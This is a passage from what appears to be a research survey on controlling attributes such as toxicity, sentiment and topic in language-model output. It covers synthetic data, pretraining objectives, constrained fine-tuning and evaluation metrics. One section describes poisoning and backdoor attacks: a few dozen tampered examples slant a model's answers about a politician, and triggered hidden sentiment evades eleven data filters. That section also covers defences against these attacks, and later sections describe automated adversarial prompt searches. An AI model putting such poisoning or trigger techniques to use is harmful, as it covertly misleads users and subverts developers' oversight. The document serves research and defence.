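| Original datasets | 22.1 | 98.9 | 41.9 | 51.4 |
| With all synthetic data | 47.6 | 77.8 | 71.1 | 82.8 |
| Without cross-labels | 44.0 | 77.3 | 61.5 | 85.4 |
| Without detailed labels | 35.3 | 84.4 | 59.9 | 71.2 |
| Without rewrites | 29.7 | 93.3 | 55.6 | 59.7 |

The share of outputs that met all three requirements more than doubled, but sentiment accuracy fell by 21 points. Someone who needed only sentiment control would have done better with the original data. With Llama-3.2-3B, overall accuracy also rose, from 25.7% to 44.5%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 94.1% to 80.5%.

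The dubious sentiment labels on news items don't seem to have caused sentiment accuracy to fall, since removing the cross-labels left it almost unchanged. Removing the rewrites, which made up only 3% of the training set, restored most of the lost accuracy. The model trained on the original data may have scored so well on sentiment because it kept writing film reviews, whose sentiment is usually obvious. When the team asked for a negative, non-toxic sentence about sports, this model wrote a complaint about a terrible film, containing swearing. The model trained on the synthetic data wrote "To conclude, Sports are not my cup of tea".

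To measure how far the attributes were still entangled, the team calculated the mutual information between them:

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the share of outputs with both attribute values, such as negative and toxic, and the sum runs over all combinations. The value is zero if toxic outputs are no more likely to be negative than other outputs, and it rises as one attribute becomes more predictive of the other. The instructions combined the attributes independently, so a perfectly controlled model would score zero.

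With the synthetic data, mutual information fell from 0.173 to 0.042 between sentiment and topic, and from 0.074 to 0.016 between topic and toxicity. Between sentiment and toxicity, it fell only from 0.331 to 0.231. GPT-3.5's safety training stops it from writing harmful text, so the team skipped toxicity in the rewriting step. This is one likely reason for the smaller drop, because GPT-3.5 couldn't supply the examples that would best separate the two attributes, such as cheerful but abusive text.

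### Synthetic requests

*PG-CE* (Zhuang and Sun, 2025) uses synthetic data to train a model to write the attribute request. Zhuang and Sun sort inputs into everyday topics, sensitive topics, professional topics and requests that break rules, and each category has templates that specify a tone, points to focus on and things to avoid. For the parking comment, the constraints might be "calm tone; focus on how to appeal; avoid insults". GPT-4o wrote the constraints for the training data, two other models scored them for relevance, professionalism, language quality and safety, and Zhuang and Sun kept the 87,053 pairs with an average score above 0.75. They then trained GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B to write constraints for new inputs, and these constraints guide the final text.

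They tested the method on GPT-2 with 25 continuations per prompt. "Toxic" in the table is the toxicity probability, usually defined as the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

| Method | Harmless prompts: toxic | Perplexity | Toxic prompts: toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 38.2% | 11.3 | 84.2% | 11.9 |
| InstructCTG | 38.6% | 23.9 | 65.7% | 27.6 |
| PG-CE | 21.2% | 12.3 | 61.9% | 14.0 |
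| DExperts | 10.0% | 32.6 | 42.2% | 33.6 |
| GeDi | 24.8% | 38.2 | 34.2% | 47.4 |

PG-CE kept the text much more fluent than the decoding-time methods but was far less effective on toxic prompts. Further pretraining of GPT-2 on selected text also outperformed PG-CE on toxicity, with 18.9% and 57.0%, at a perplexity of about 20 to 22. GPT-2 is not instruction-tuned, which may limit how well it follows a written constraint.

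On Llama 3 8B, the constraints lowered the toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 15% to 7%, and the average output grew from 15 to 26 tokens. Zhuang and Sun also say that the model refused less often, but this effect is uncertain because their table gives a fall from 12% to 5% and their text gives one from 9.12% to 8.05%.

The method also made text easier to read. When Llama 2 summarised news articles, the constraints raised a standard readability score from 54 to 80. Overlap with the reference summaries fell from 34.6 to 25.0, perhaps because the simpler summaries left things out or perhaps only because they used different words.

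Other projects control the generation of training data more directly. In *Icon²* (2025), a model writes a preferred and a rejected response to each instruction by shifting its internal activations in opposite directions. This takes two attempts, whereas the usual approach is to sample many responses to try to find two that differ clearly. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) trains the generator to write examples that give another model a chosen property. It rewards each example separately, which avoids training a new model to obtain a single reward.

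### What the student learns besides the attribute

A model trained on another model's text can pick up more than the requested attribute. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general set of 52,000 instructions with responses written by an OpenAI model. The fine-tuned model's answers to political questions moved to the left, although Alpaca isn't a political dataset. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that Alpaca contains some ideological content.

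The student may also learn the teacher's phrasing instead of the attribute. If one model writes every polite example and begins half of them with "I completely understand your frustration", the student can learn to open with that sentence and then be as rude as before. A classifier trained on the same teacher's output might still label the result polite.

Chen and colleagues trained models on slanted answers about one topic and found that the slant spread to others. GPT-4 had both written the training answers and graded the outputs, so the result might have come from GPT-4 recognising its own partisan phrases. To check this, they gave the models a political test of 62 questions written by people, and scored the answers with the test's own algorithm and with a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The results moved in the same directions as before, so GPT-4's recognition of its own phrasing can't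 explain the whole effect.

Low diversity makes such shortcuts easier to learn, and ordinary quality filters may make this worse. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* reports that standard filters for pretraining data favour structured, informative text over social conversation, and that model-written comments contain more of that structure. These filters could therefore remove the quarrels and jokes that might teach a model about rudeness and humour. *It's All Training* also warns that errors can enter the data unchecked, and that repeatedly training models on model outputs can narrow the range of their writing.

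### Slanted and triggered examples

This sensitivity to training data also lets someone install an attribute on purpose. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers on attacks that tamper with training. It cites experiments by Chen and colleagues as evidence that 100 to 500 slanted responses are enough to change a model's political leaning.

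In the runs behind that figure, Llama-2-7B was trained only on slanted examples. A hundred left-leaning answers about gender moved its answers on economics and race almost to the left end of the scale, but a hundred right-leaning ones barely changed its answers on immigration. In a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 slanted examples with all 52,000 from Alpaca. The model's leaning still shifted substantially, though the slanted examples made up only about 2% of the data.

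An attack with a narrower aim needs even less poisoned data. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, tampered with 52 of Alpaca's training examples, or 0.1%, and the share of negative answers about one politician rose from 0% to 40%. The share reached 26% with 26 tampered examples and 44.5% with 520, and tampering with 520 hardly changed the quality of answers to general instructions.

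Yan and colleagues also instructed the untampered model to be subtly more negative about the politician, but only 11% of its answers were negative. For this small model, training examples therefore controlled sentiment much better than an instruction did. InstructCTG used a million pairs for each category of constraint, but it had to train the model to follow many different requests. A model has already learned from pretraining what negative text looks like, so a few dozen examples may be enough to make it write that way about one subject.

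Ordinary benchmarks can miss bias introduced by synthetic training data. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), training on harmless-looking synthetic text raised the share of biased answers about race from 20% to 70%, and about social class from 19% to 80%. Scores on science, mathematics and programming tests changed by about a tenth of a point.

### How well the defences work

The defence that takes the least effort is to filter the data before training. Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the quality of every example and discarded those with low ratings. This removed most of the tampered examples in most of their tests, because the responses didn't quite fit the instructions. The model's answers returned to roughly normal in three of six sentiment tests and were still slanted, but less so, in the other three.

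Developers can also look for the training examples that most influenced a suspicious behaviour. *f-INE* (2025) ranks examples by this influence, and the top fifth of its ranking contained over 60% of the slanted instructions about one politician, compared with 44% for an earlier method. Deleting that fifth would still leave up to 40% of the slanted instructions in the data. If the method worked equally well on Yan and colleagues' 52 examples, about 20 would remain, not far below the 26 that had a clear effect.

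Some tampering gets past every filter researchers have tried on it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher model's hidden sentiment reached its students despite eleven defences applied to the data, and that the main filters caught less than 6% of the examples. Questioning the trained models directly worked better. It revealed signs of a problem in every test of the simple attack, but it also raised suspicions in 30% of tests on a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the sentiment appeared only in response to a trigger, a particular cue in the prompt.

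Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, try to remove behaviour that an attacker has tied to a trigger, without knowing what the trigger is. The developer adds harmless triggers to the training data, each paired with a string of random words, which encourages the model to process all triggers similarly. A second round of training, with 128 clean examples, teaches the model to answer normally when the developer's triggers appear, and this also weakens the attacker's trigger.

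Kim and Lee tested the defence on Llama-2-7B after tampering with 20% of its training data, far more than the 0.1% that was enough for Yan and colleagues. The attackers' triggers produced toxic replies 84% to 96% of the time before the defence was applied and less than 1% of the time afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples left the rate at 80% or more for three of the four triggers. However, the defence depends on careful tuning. With six harmless triggers instead of four, a smaller model still gave toxic replies 39% to 97% of the time, perhaps because it had learned to give an odd response to any odd input.

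When Yan and colleagues asked for accurate, unbiased answers in every prompt, the slanted sentiment of the Alpaca models barely changed. On a tampered version of the larger GPT-3.5, the same request reduced negative answers about the politician from 29% to 12%, still well above the 0.5% from a clean model.

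## Training on attribute scores

InstructCTG turns a classifier's scores into labels and the labels into requests, but developers can also train on the scores more directly. They can discard text with a bad score, mark it with a control token, penalise the model for predicting it, or limit the average score of the model's own outputs.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several of these options in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used a toxicity classifier called Detoxify to score every sentence in 3.32 billion tokens of mixed text, then trained models from scratch on that text. Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the small GPT-2. They ran the same comparison for personal data, such as phone numbers, and for badly formatted code. The models are tiny by current standards, but later work builds on the same objectives.

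### What each objective rewards

Let x be a document with sentences x₁, x₂, x₃, …, and let R(xᵢ) be the score of sentence xᵢ. For toxicity, R is the negative of the classifier's probability of toxicity, so it ranges from −1 (certainly toxic) to 0 (harmless). Training maximizes the chosen objective over all the documents.

Ordinary pretraining rewards the model for predicting every document, whatever its tone:

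log P(x)

Filtering rewards the model for predicting clean documents and ignores the rest:

log P(x) if the average R in x is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise

Korbak and colleagues repeated the clean documents so that the filtered model trained on as many tokens as the others.

Conditional training rewards the model for predicting all the text, with advance notice of which sentences are bad:

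log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, c₃, x₃, …)

Here cᵢ is a control token that means "good" if R(xᵢ) reaches the threshold and "bad" otherwise. The developer supplies the "good" token at generation time. CTRL's tokens worked the same way but marked the source of a whole text.

Unlikelihood training rewards the model for predicting good sentences and for giving a low probability to each word w of a bad one:

Σ log P(xᵢ | earlier text), over good sentences, + α × Σ log(1 − P(w | earlier text)), over words in bad sentences

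If "idiotic" appears in a bad sentence and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the second part contributes log 0.2, or −1.61. Lowering the probability to 0.05 shrinks that penalty to −0.05. The penalty also applies to "your" and "is" in the same sentence, although nothing is wrong with those words. A later method, *IF-GUIDE* (2025), chooses what to suppress by estimating how much it influences toxic output.

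Reward-weighted regression rewards the model for predicting everything, but more for cleaner sentences:

Σ log P(xᵢ | earlier text) × exp(R(xᵢ) / β)

In the toxicity experiment β was 1, so a harmless sentence had a weight of 1 and a certainly toxic one a weight of 0.37. The model therefore still learned to imitate the worst sentences, only more slowly. Advantage-weighted regression replaces R with R − V, where V is the model's running estimate of the score, and so gives extra weight to sentences that turn out cleaner than expected:

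Σ log P(w | earlier text) × exp((R(xᵢ) − V) / β)

A second term, left out here, trains the model to estimate V accurately.

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. Filtering was the second most effective method, and unlikelihood also reduced toxicity substantially, but the two weighted methods reduced it little. Conditional training barely affected general ability. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the conditional model did slightly better than the ordinary one, while the unlikelihood model did very badly, perhaps because it had learned to avoid many harmless words.

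Detoxify both labelled the training sentences and graded the samples, so part of the improvement may reflect agreement with Detoxify's mistakes. A sentence counted as bad if its toxicity probability was above 0.00056, a threshold so strict that many harmless sentences presumably exceed it. This strictness probably helped, because a "good" token reserved for the mildest sentences gives the model more information about what comes next than a label that covers nearly all web text.

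### Why marked text can teach more than removed text

A model trained in the ordinary way has to guess what kind of text it is continuing. Its prediction is a mixture:

P(next word | text so far) = P(good | text so far) × P(next word | text so far, good) + P(bad | text so far) × P(next word | text so far, bad)

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use a formula of this kind to explain why prompts have so much power over a model. The model estimates from the text so far whether that text is good or bad, so whoever writes it also determines the estimate. Suppose the next word is an insult 1% of the time in good text and 40% of the time in bad text. After a calm opening, the model might put the chance of bad text at 2%, which makes the probability of an insult 1.8%. After the furious parking comment, it might put that chance at 90%, which raises the probability of an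 insult to 36%. A conditional model that has received the "good" token doesn't need this estimate, so in this idealised example the probability stays at 1%.

In real text, a furious opening also affects what good text looks like after it, so the model needs examples of good sentences that follow bad ones. Labeling each sentence separately provides these examples, because an angry web page often contains a civil sentence. InstructCTG's templates can't provide them because they label whole texts. Korbak and colleagues found that labeling each sentence worked much better than labeling whole documents, and these examples may be one reason.

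A model trained on filtered data sees hardly any toxic text, so an angry prompt is unlike anything it was trained on, and it hasn't learned how to respond. It also misses whatever else the discarded documents could have taught it.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, compared filtering out toxic text with labelling it, using larger models. They scored passages of 2,000 tokens for toxicity and put a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before most of those scoring below 0.1, and a sentence marking the passage as toxic before most of those scoring 0.5 or more. To test filtering, they trained other models on data in which clean passages replaced the high-scoring ones, about 4% of the total. Across four models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the toxicity probability by 17% and the added sentences lowered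 it by 61%. With 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 20% and 70%. Most of the benefit of the added sentences appeared only when the non-toxic sentence also preceded the prompt at generation time.

A model can also be trained with the score itself written before each passage. Using two coarse values, 0.1 and 0.5, reduced a small model's toxicity probability by 36%, but using exact scores to two decimal places reduced it by only 7%. Each exact value appears in fewer examples, so the model has less opportunity to learn what it means.

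Training on toxic text can make a model's toxicity easier to control later, even if the text isn't marked as toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained others on the same text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts that tend to draw toxic text. Preference training is further training on pairs of better and worse responses.

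| Pretraining data | No control | Written request | Weak steering | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 31.2 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 29.7 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 46.1 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 13.0 |

A written request to avoid toxicity had almost no effect on the model trained only on clean text, but it nearly halved the toxicity of the model also trained on 4chan. Li and colleagues suggest that because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, a rare feature has to share a direction with unrelated ones. On their account, more toxic text gives toxicity a more distinct direction, so a developer can steer the model away from it with less damage to other features. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the model's activations detected toxicity more accurately after training on 4chan. With much more than 10% 4chan data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

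Without any control, the model trained on 4chan was 1.5 times as toxic as the clean one (first column of the table), so an attacker who disabled the control would get a more toxic model than if they had attacked the clean one.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in clean data, though they measured how often models complied with harmful requests rather than toxic wording. A 1.7-billion-parameter model complied 38.8% of the time after training on raw data and 43.8% after training on only the safest part. Adding harmful passages that another model had rewritten with explanations of the harm lowered the rate to 33.6%.

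Some kinds of filtering don't have this drawback. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing whole medical documents made models harder to control on medical questions, but removing individual medical tokens did not. It suggests this is because the model learns to tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. This distinction is unlikely to help with toxicity, because most of the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones. Developers still filter their data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content before pretraining and adding separate safety training afterwards.

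### A search for prompts that cause toxic text

Korbak and colleagues also tested their models against an automated adversary, which began with a pool of prompts known to provoke toxic text. In each of ten rounds, another language model wrote new prompts, guided by those that had worked best so far, and the new prompts joined the pool. The team scored 512 continuations of every prompt and repeated the whole search ten times for each model.

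Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity. It also did unusually well on a fixed set of difficult prompts, so its advantage didn't depend on the search. However, it was the least robust method on personal data, and it scored very poorly on general ability. Conditional training and filtering were the most robust overall. After ten rounds, the conditional model's scores on toxicity and personal data were as little as a tenth of the ordinary model's.

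None of the methods stopped the search from making progress. The average score of the prompts in the pool kept rising for every objective, with no clear plateau by the tenth round. That average includes the early, weaker prompts, so it probably understates how much toxicity the latest prompts caused.

The team also restricted the adversary by always placing the "good" token before its prompt and setting the probability of the "bad" token to zero. The adversary could invite toxic text but couldn't cancel the request for good text, so the experiment didn't test the equivalent of a contrary instruction.

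### Control learned early or late

Instruction tuning happens after pretraining, when the model has already learned to imitate all kinds of text. To test whether this delay matters, Korbak and colleagues pretrained models normally for 50% or 90% of the tokens and used the scores only for the rest. Neither matched the models that used conditional training throughout. On personal data, the average score was 0.0013 when conditional training began at the start, 0.0018 when it began halfway and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The gap on toxicity was also large.

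The models that started conditional training late were also less robust. On personal data, the adversary needed ten rounds to push the fully conditional model to a score that one of the late-started models reached after one round.

Taken at face value, this is bad news for instruction tuning, which usually makes up far less than a tenth of training. Korbak and colleagues cite shares between 0.2% and 1.6%. If control depends on how much of the training involves the attribute, a brief final stage should produce weak control that a determined user can undo.

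Results from a 124-million-parameter model don't settle the question, though. The models that started late had to learn two new control tokens, and their performance dropped noticeably for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run. Instructions in ordinary words avoid most of that drop. A larger model can also recognize toxicity and sentiment better before instruction tuning begins, so it may need much less training to act on a request. For instance, 52 tampered examples were enough to change a 7-billion-parameter model's sentiment about a politician. But larger models also forget less of what they learned in pretraining, including the habits that a developer wants to suppress.

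Maini and colleagues provide some evidence from a model about fourteen times as large. They inserted a warning token at random points in harmful passages, either during pretraining or only during instruction tuning. When generating text, their method extends several drafts at once and repeatedly drops the half most likely to continue with the warning token. After a little further training on school mathematics, the model that had learned the token in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, and the one that had learned it during instruction tuning complied with about 30%. This comparison may overstate the token's effect, since the 8% matches the score of their complete system, which was also trained on rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons. With those additions but no token, the compliance rate was 20%.

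However, starting earlier isn't always better. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same methods but started them at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. With ordinary sampling, the later starts usually produced the safest models. With the method that drops risky drafts, models were generally safest when trained with the token from the beginning, probably because that method depends on predicting the token accurately. Before instruction tuning, models trained only on safe text were the least safe.

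### Constraining the average score

Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, work with a finished model and apply the score to what it writes. Let C(x, y) be 1 if a classifier accepts the response y to the prompt x, and 0 if it calls the response toxic. The constraint is that, for every prompt,

average of C(x, y) over the model's own responses ≥ δ

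If δ is 0.95, at most 5% of the responses to any prompt may be toxic. Meng and colleagues set δ to 1, which allows none.

Many models would satisfy the constraint, including one that answers every prompt with "Thank you". The method therefore looks for the distribution q that satisfies it while staying as close as possible to the current model p. When δ = 1, the answer is

q(next word | text so far) ∝ p(next word | text so far) × S(text so far + next word)

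where S is the probability that the finished text will be acceptable. This is the formula for decoding-time control with α = 1, and S does the same job as FUDGE's classifier for unfinished text. FUDGE applies the formula whenever it generates a word, whereas Meng and colleagues use it to change the model's parameters, by minimising

loss = next-word loss on the training text + λ × KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are identical and grows as p moves away from q. λ sets the weight of this term.

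Training repeats three steps:

1. Collect responses, weighted by how likely the current model is to write them, and label each one with the classifier.
2. Use the labels to train a smaller model to estimate S from unfinished text.
3. Fine-tune the main model with the loss above, using the new estimate of q.

The three steps must be repeated because q depends on p, which changes every round. Running them in parallel, each using the previous round's results, made training three times as fast and worked about equally well.

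On Llama 7B, five rounds reduced the share of toxic responses from 23.0% to 10.9%. Applying S only at decoding time reduced it to 14.4%, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for responses with low toxicity scores, reduced it to 12.3%.

Training only on toxicity data damages a model's other abilities, so Meng and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of Wikipedia text. On this text, the adaptive version penalizes moving away from the original model instead of from q. The table shows the results for Llama 7B in per cent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

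| Method | Toxic responses | MMLU | Common-sense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0 | 35.1 | 75.6 |
| Filtering the fine-tuning data | 21.9 | 34.6 | 75.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 33.6 | 73.2 |
| Decoding-time control | 16.8 | 31.1 | 71.4 |
| Constraint, not adaptive | 13.6 | 30.4 | 71.9 |
| Constraint, adaptive | 14.2 | 33.9 | 73.6 |

The adaptive version removed more toxicity than reinforcement learning and lost slightly less ability. The share of toxic responses from Falcon 7B, a less toxic model, fell from 14.0% to 7.3%, and its scores dropped 1.1 points on MMLU and 1.6 on common-sense reasoning. Filtering had little effect here, which isn't surprising, since the models had already learned from toxic text in pretraining.

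Although δ was 1, one in seven of Llama's responses was still toxic. The constraint is only a penalty in the loss, so training balances it against the next-word loss and doesn't guarantee that the limit holds for any particular prompt. The same classifier defined the constraint and scored the results. Meng and colleagues warn that a poor classifier could teach the model superficial shortcuts.

In a further experiment, fine-tuning Llama to recognise toxic comments raised a standard measure of its accuracy from 0.910 to 0.966, but also raised the average toxicity of its own writing from 0.315 to 0.344. With the constraint, accuracy rose to 0.959 and toxicity fell to 0.288.

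### Asking for a particular score

SteerLM lets a user ask for, say, high helpfulness and low humour by including scores for those attributes in the request. In the method as *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, developers first train a model to predict human ratings of a response, in this case on nine attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. They use this model to rate a large set of existing responses, then fine-tune a language model to write each response given the prompt and the response's ratings. This is conditional training applied during fine-tuning, with several graded attributes in place of "good" and "bad".

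A model trained in this way may not deliver the score that the user asks for. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in SteerLM's training checks the attributes of the model's own responses. SteerLM 2.0 adds such a check. If a stands for the requested ratings, Bayes' rule gives the ideal distribution of responses:

P(y | x, a) ∝ P(y | x) × P(a | x, y)

The rating predictor gives the last factor. The original SteerLM model writes several responses to each prompt, and further training moves the new model's probabilities for those responses towards their ideal values.

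Scores also give very little information about what is wrong with a response. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) replaces them with comments written by GPT-3.5 in ordinary language. In a dialogue test, the model trained on comments remained about as fluent as the original model, while a version of SteerLM had very high perplexity. That version differed from the published SteerLM in several ways, so the result may not apply to the published method.

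Castillo and colleagues return to pretraining and extend the "good" and "bad" tokens to 844 features of meaning and style, which they found by analysing another language model's activations. For each stretch of text, the tokens mark some features as present and others as absent. A separate part of the network processes these tokens and passes the result to the part that generates text. Information can't flow the other way, so the text of a prompt can't directly alter the requested features. The team also spliced unrelated passages together in the training data, which made the earlier text a poorer guide to what came next and forced the model to rely on the features.

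They compared their 3-billion-parameter model with Pythia 2.8B, an ordinary model they had fine-tuned to follow either written requests for a concept or SteerLM-style lists of scores. Without an attack, written requests produced the requested concept more strongly than the new method did, but they were easier to undo. When an automated search added text designed to remove the concept, the new model kept 92% of its original concept score, compared with 85% for written requests and 73% for lists of scores. A stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, defeated 2 of 37 concepts in the new model, 21 of 47 with written requests and 11 of 33 with lists of scores.

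A smaller experiment compared two models of similar size trained on the same data. A 412-million-parameter version scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for the requested concept after the attacks on its input. The comparison model, which had 399 million parameters and was controlled only after training, scored at most 0.83. This supports Korbak and colleagues' finding that early training makes control more robust, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the comparison model also lacked the separate channel for requests. The tests covered 50 concepts and did not focus on toxicity.

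Despite the separate channel, attackers who could write directly into the 3-billion-parameter model's internal activations weakened its control about as much as they weakened other methods. The model also scored 35% on MMLU, against 39% for the fine-tuned Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower score to repeating their training data nearly ten times, which they did partly because labelling text takes a lot of computation. Korbak and colleagues had expected scoring text to take little computation compared with pretraining, but Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much as pretraining.

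## How attribute control is measured

Researchers usually measure attribute control by giving a model a fixed set of prompts, sampling one or more outputs for each, and scoring the outputs with an attribute classifier. For sentiment and topic, control accuracy is the share of outputs for which the classifier's most probable label matches the request. For toxicity, the classifier gives each output a score from 0 to 1, and outputs that score above 0.5 usually count as toxic.

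The best-known toxicity prompts come from *RealToxicityPrompts*, a paper and dataset. The paper scored sentences from an open copy of GPT-2's training text using Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Because toxic sentences are rare, it drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale instead of sampling at random. It then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic by themselves, and about 77,000 are not.

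Over a third of the 77,000 "non-toxic" prompts, roughly 28,000 or more, are the openings of sentences that were toxic as a whole. Half of the original sentences, about 50,000, scored 0.5 or more, but only 22,000 of the first halves did. In the standard test, a model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones.

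Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its classifier's score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text with a score of 0.7 therefore isn't necessarily worse than one with 0.5.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw set the score's scale on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. A score of 0.5 therefore means a 50% chance of being toxic only when about half the texts being scored are toxic. If 2% of a model's outputs are toxic and the classifier otherwise behaves the same way, an output that scores 0.5 has about a 2% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.9 has about a 16% chance.

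### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a model continues three prompts four times each, and a classifier gives the continuations these (invented) scores.

| Prompt | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Mean | Highest | Any above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No |
| Irritated | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Furious | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Yes |

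Mean toxicity is the average of all twelve scores, 0.27. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of each prompt's highest score, (0.20 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.57. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one score above 0.5, which is two out of three, or 67%. Some benchmarks also report the toxic fraction, the share of all outputs that score above 0.5. Here that is three out of twelve, or 25%.

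In symbols, if sᵢⱼ is the score of sample j for prompt i, with n prompts and k samples for each, then

mean toxicity = (1 / nk) × Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

expected maximum toxicity = (1 / n) × Σᵢ max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ)

toxicity probability = (1 / n) × (number of prompts for which max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ) > 0.5)

These measures can rank models differently. A model whose outputs all scored 0.40 would have a higher mean than the model in the table, but a lower expected maximum (0.40) and a toxicity probability of zero.

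The two worst-case measures also depend on k. If each output has a probability p of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic output in k samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 2%, that chance is 10% for 5 samples, 18% for 10 and 40% for 25. This affects some published comparisons. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports a toxicity probability of 17% for PPLM on non-toxic prompts, against 48% for plain GPT-2, but it uses only 10 samples per prompt for PPLM because PPLM is so slow. With 10 samples, plain GPT-2's figure would have been between 23% and 48%, so part of the improvement may come from using fewer samples for PPLM.

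Output length also affects measurement. Welbl and colleagues observed that 20 tokens can be too few to judge, and that cutting a text off mid-word can make a harmless word look like a swear word. The classifier and human raters tended to agree more on longer continuations. Very long outputs are also a problem, because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation omitted.

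### Good scores for the wrong reasons

Bland replies such as "Thank you" get almost perfect scores for low toxicity and positive sentiment, and refusals score just as well on toxicity. Researchers therefore also measure fluency and variety, but these measures are also incomplete.

Perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, penalises unusual words even when they fit. In their comparison of twelve systems, Lorandi and Belz also used SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, which corrects for this:

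SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log of the product of each word's overall frequency) / length

SLOR corrects for rare words, which lower both a sentence's probability and the product of its words' frequencies, so the two effects partly cancel. The correction mattered most for the chat models. On the sentiment task, Falcon 40B Instruct had a perplexity of 1,911 and the most fluent system had 17, but their SLOR scores were close, at 12.7 and 13.2. Without the chat models, perplexity and SLOR agreed almost perfectly.

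Lorandi and Belz measured variety as the share of distinct word sequences in the outputs, which would be low for a model that always says "Thank you". On the topic task, only 8.5% of CTRL's three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 59% to 89% for the other systems, although CTRL had the best fluency score. None of these measures shows whether the output relates to the prompt, so Welbl and colleagues had people rate whether each continuation matched its prompt in topic and style.

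The circularity that weakens the results for InstructCTG and for Korbak and colleagues' models was also common with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used it to label training data, filter pretraining text and then grade the resulting models. An early version of Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. If developers filter training data with such a classifier, the model trains on fewer such sentences and writes fewer of them, and the same classifier then gives it a better toxicity score.

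Welbl and colleagues tried to avoid grading a model with the same classifier used to control it. They filtered the outputs of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a separate classifier, drawing up to four continuations and returning the first that scored below 0.01, and used Perspective for grading. The separation was incomplete because they also used Perspective to filter the training text. Combining both filters with PPLM cut the toxicity probability from 87% to 8% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% on the others. Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, but they often disagreed with the high Perspective scores that remained.

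Some of this disagreement is expected, because false alarms make up a larger share of the high scores as toxic outputs become rarer. Past a certain point, lowering the score further mostly removes harmless text that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic. Welbl and colleagues found that their detoxified models became worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects.

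### Twelve systems under equal conditions

Until recently, developers tested most attribute-control systems with prompts and classifiers of their own choosing. Lorandi and Belz searched the literature for systems with usable code and ran ten of them, along with two chat models, on the same four sets of text openings. For sentiment and topic, three classifiers graded every output. The table gives sentiment control accuracy, in per cent, for six of the systems. Prior CTG and DisCup both steer GPT-2 with learned prefixes, while LLaMA-2 received only a plain request ("zero-shot" prompting).

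| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| DisCup | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
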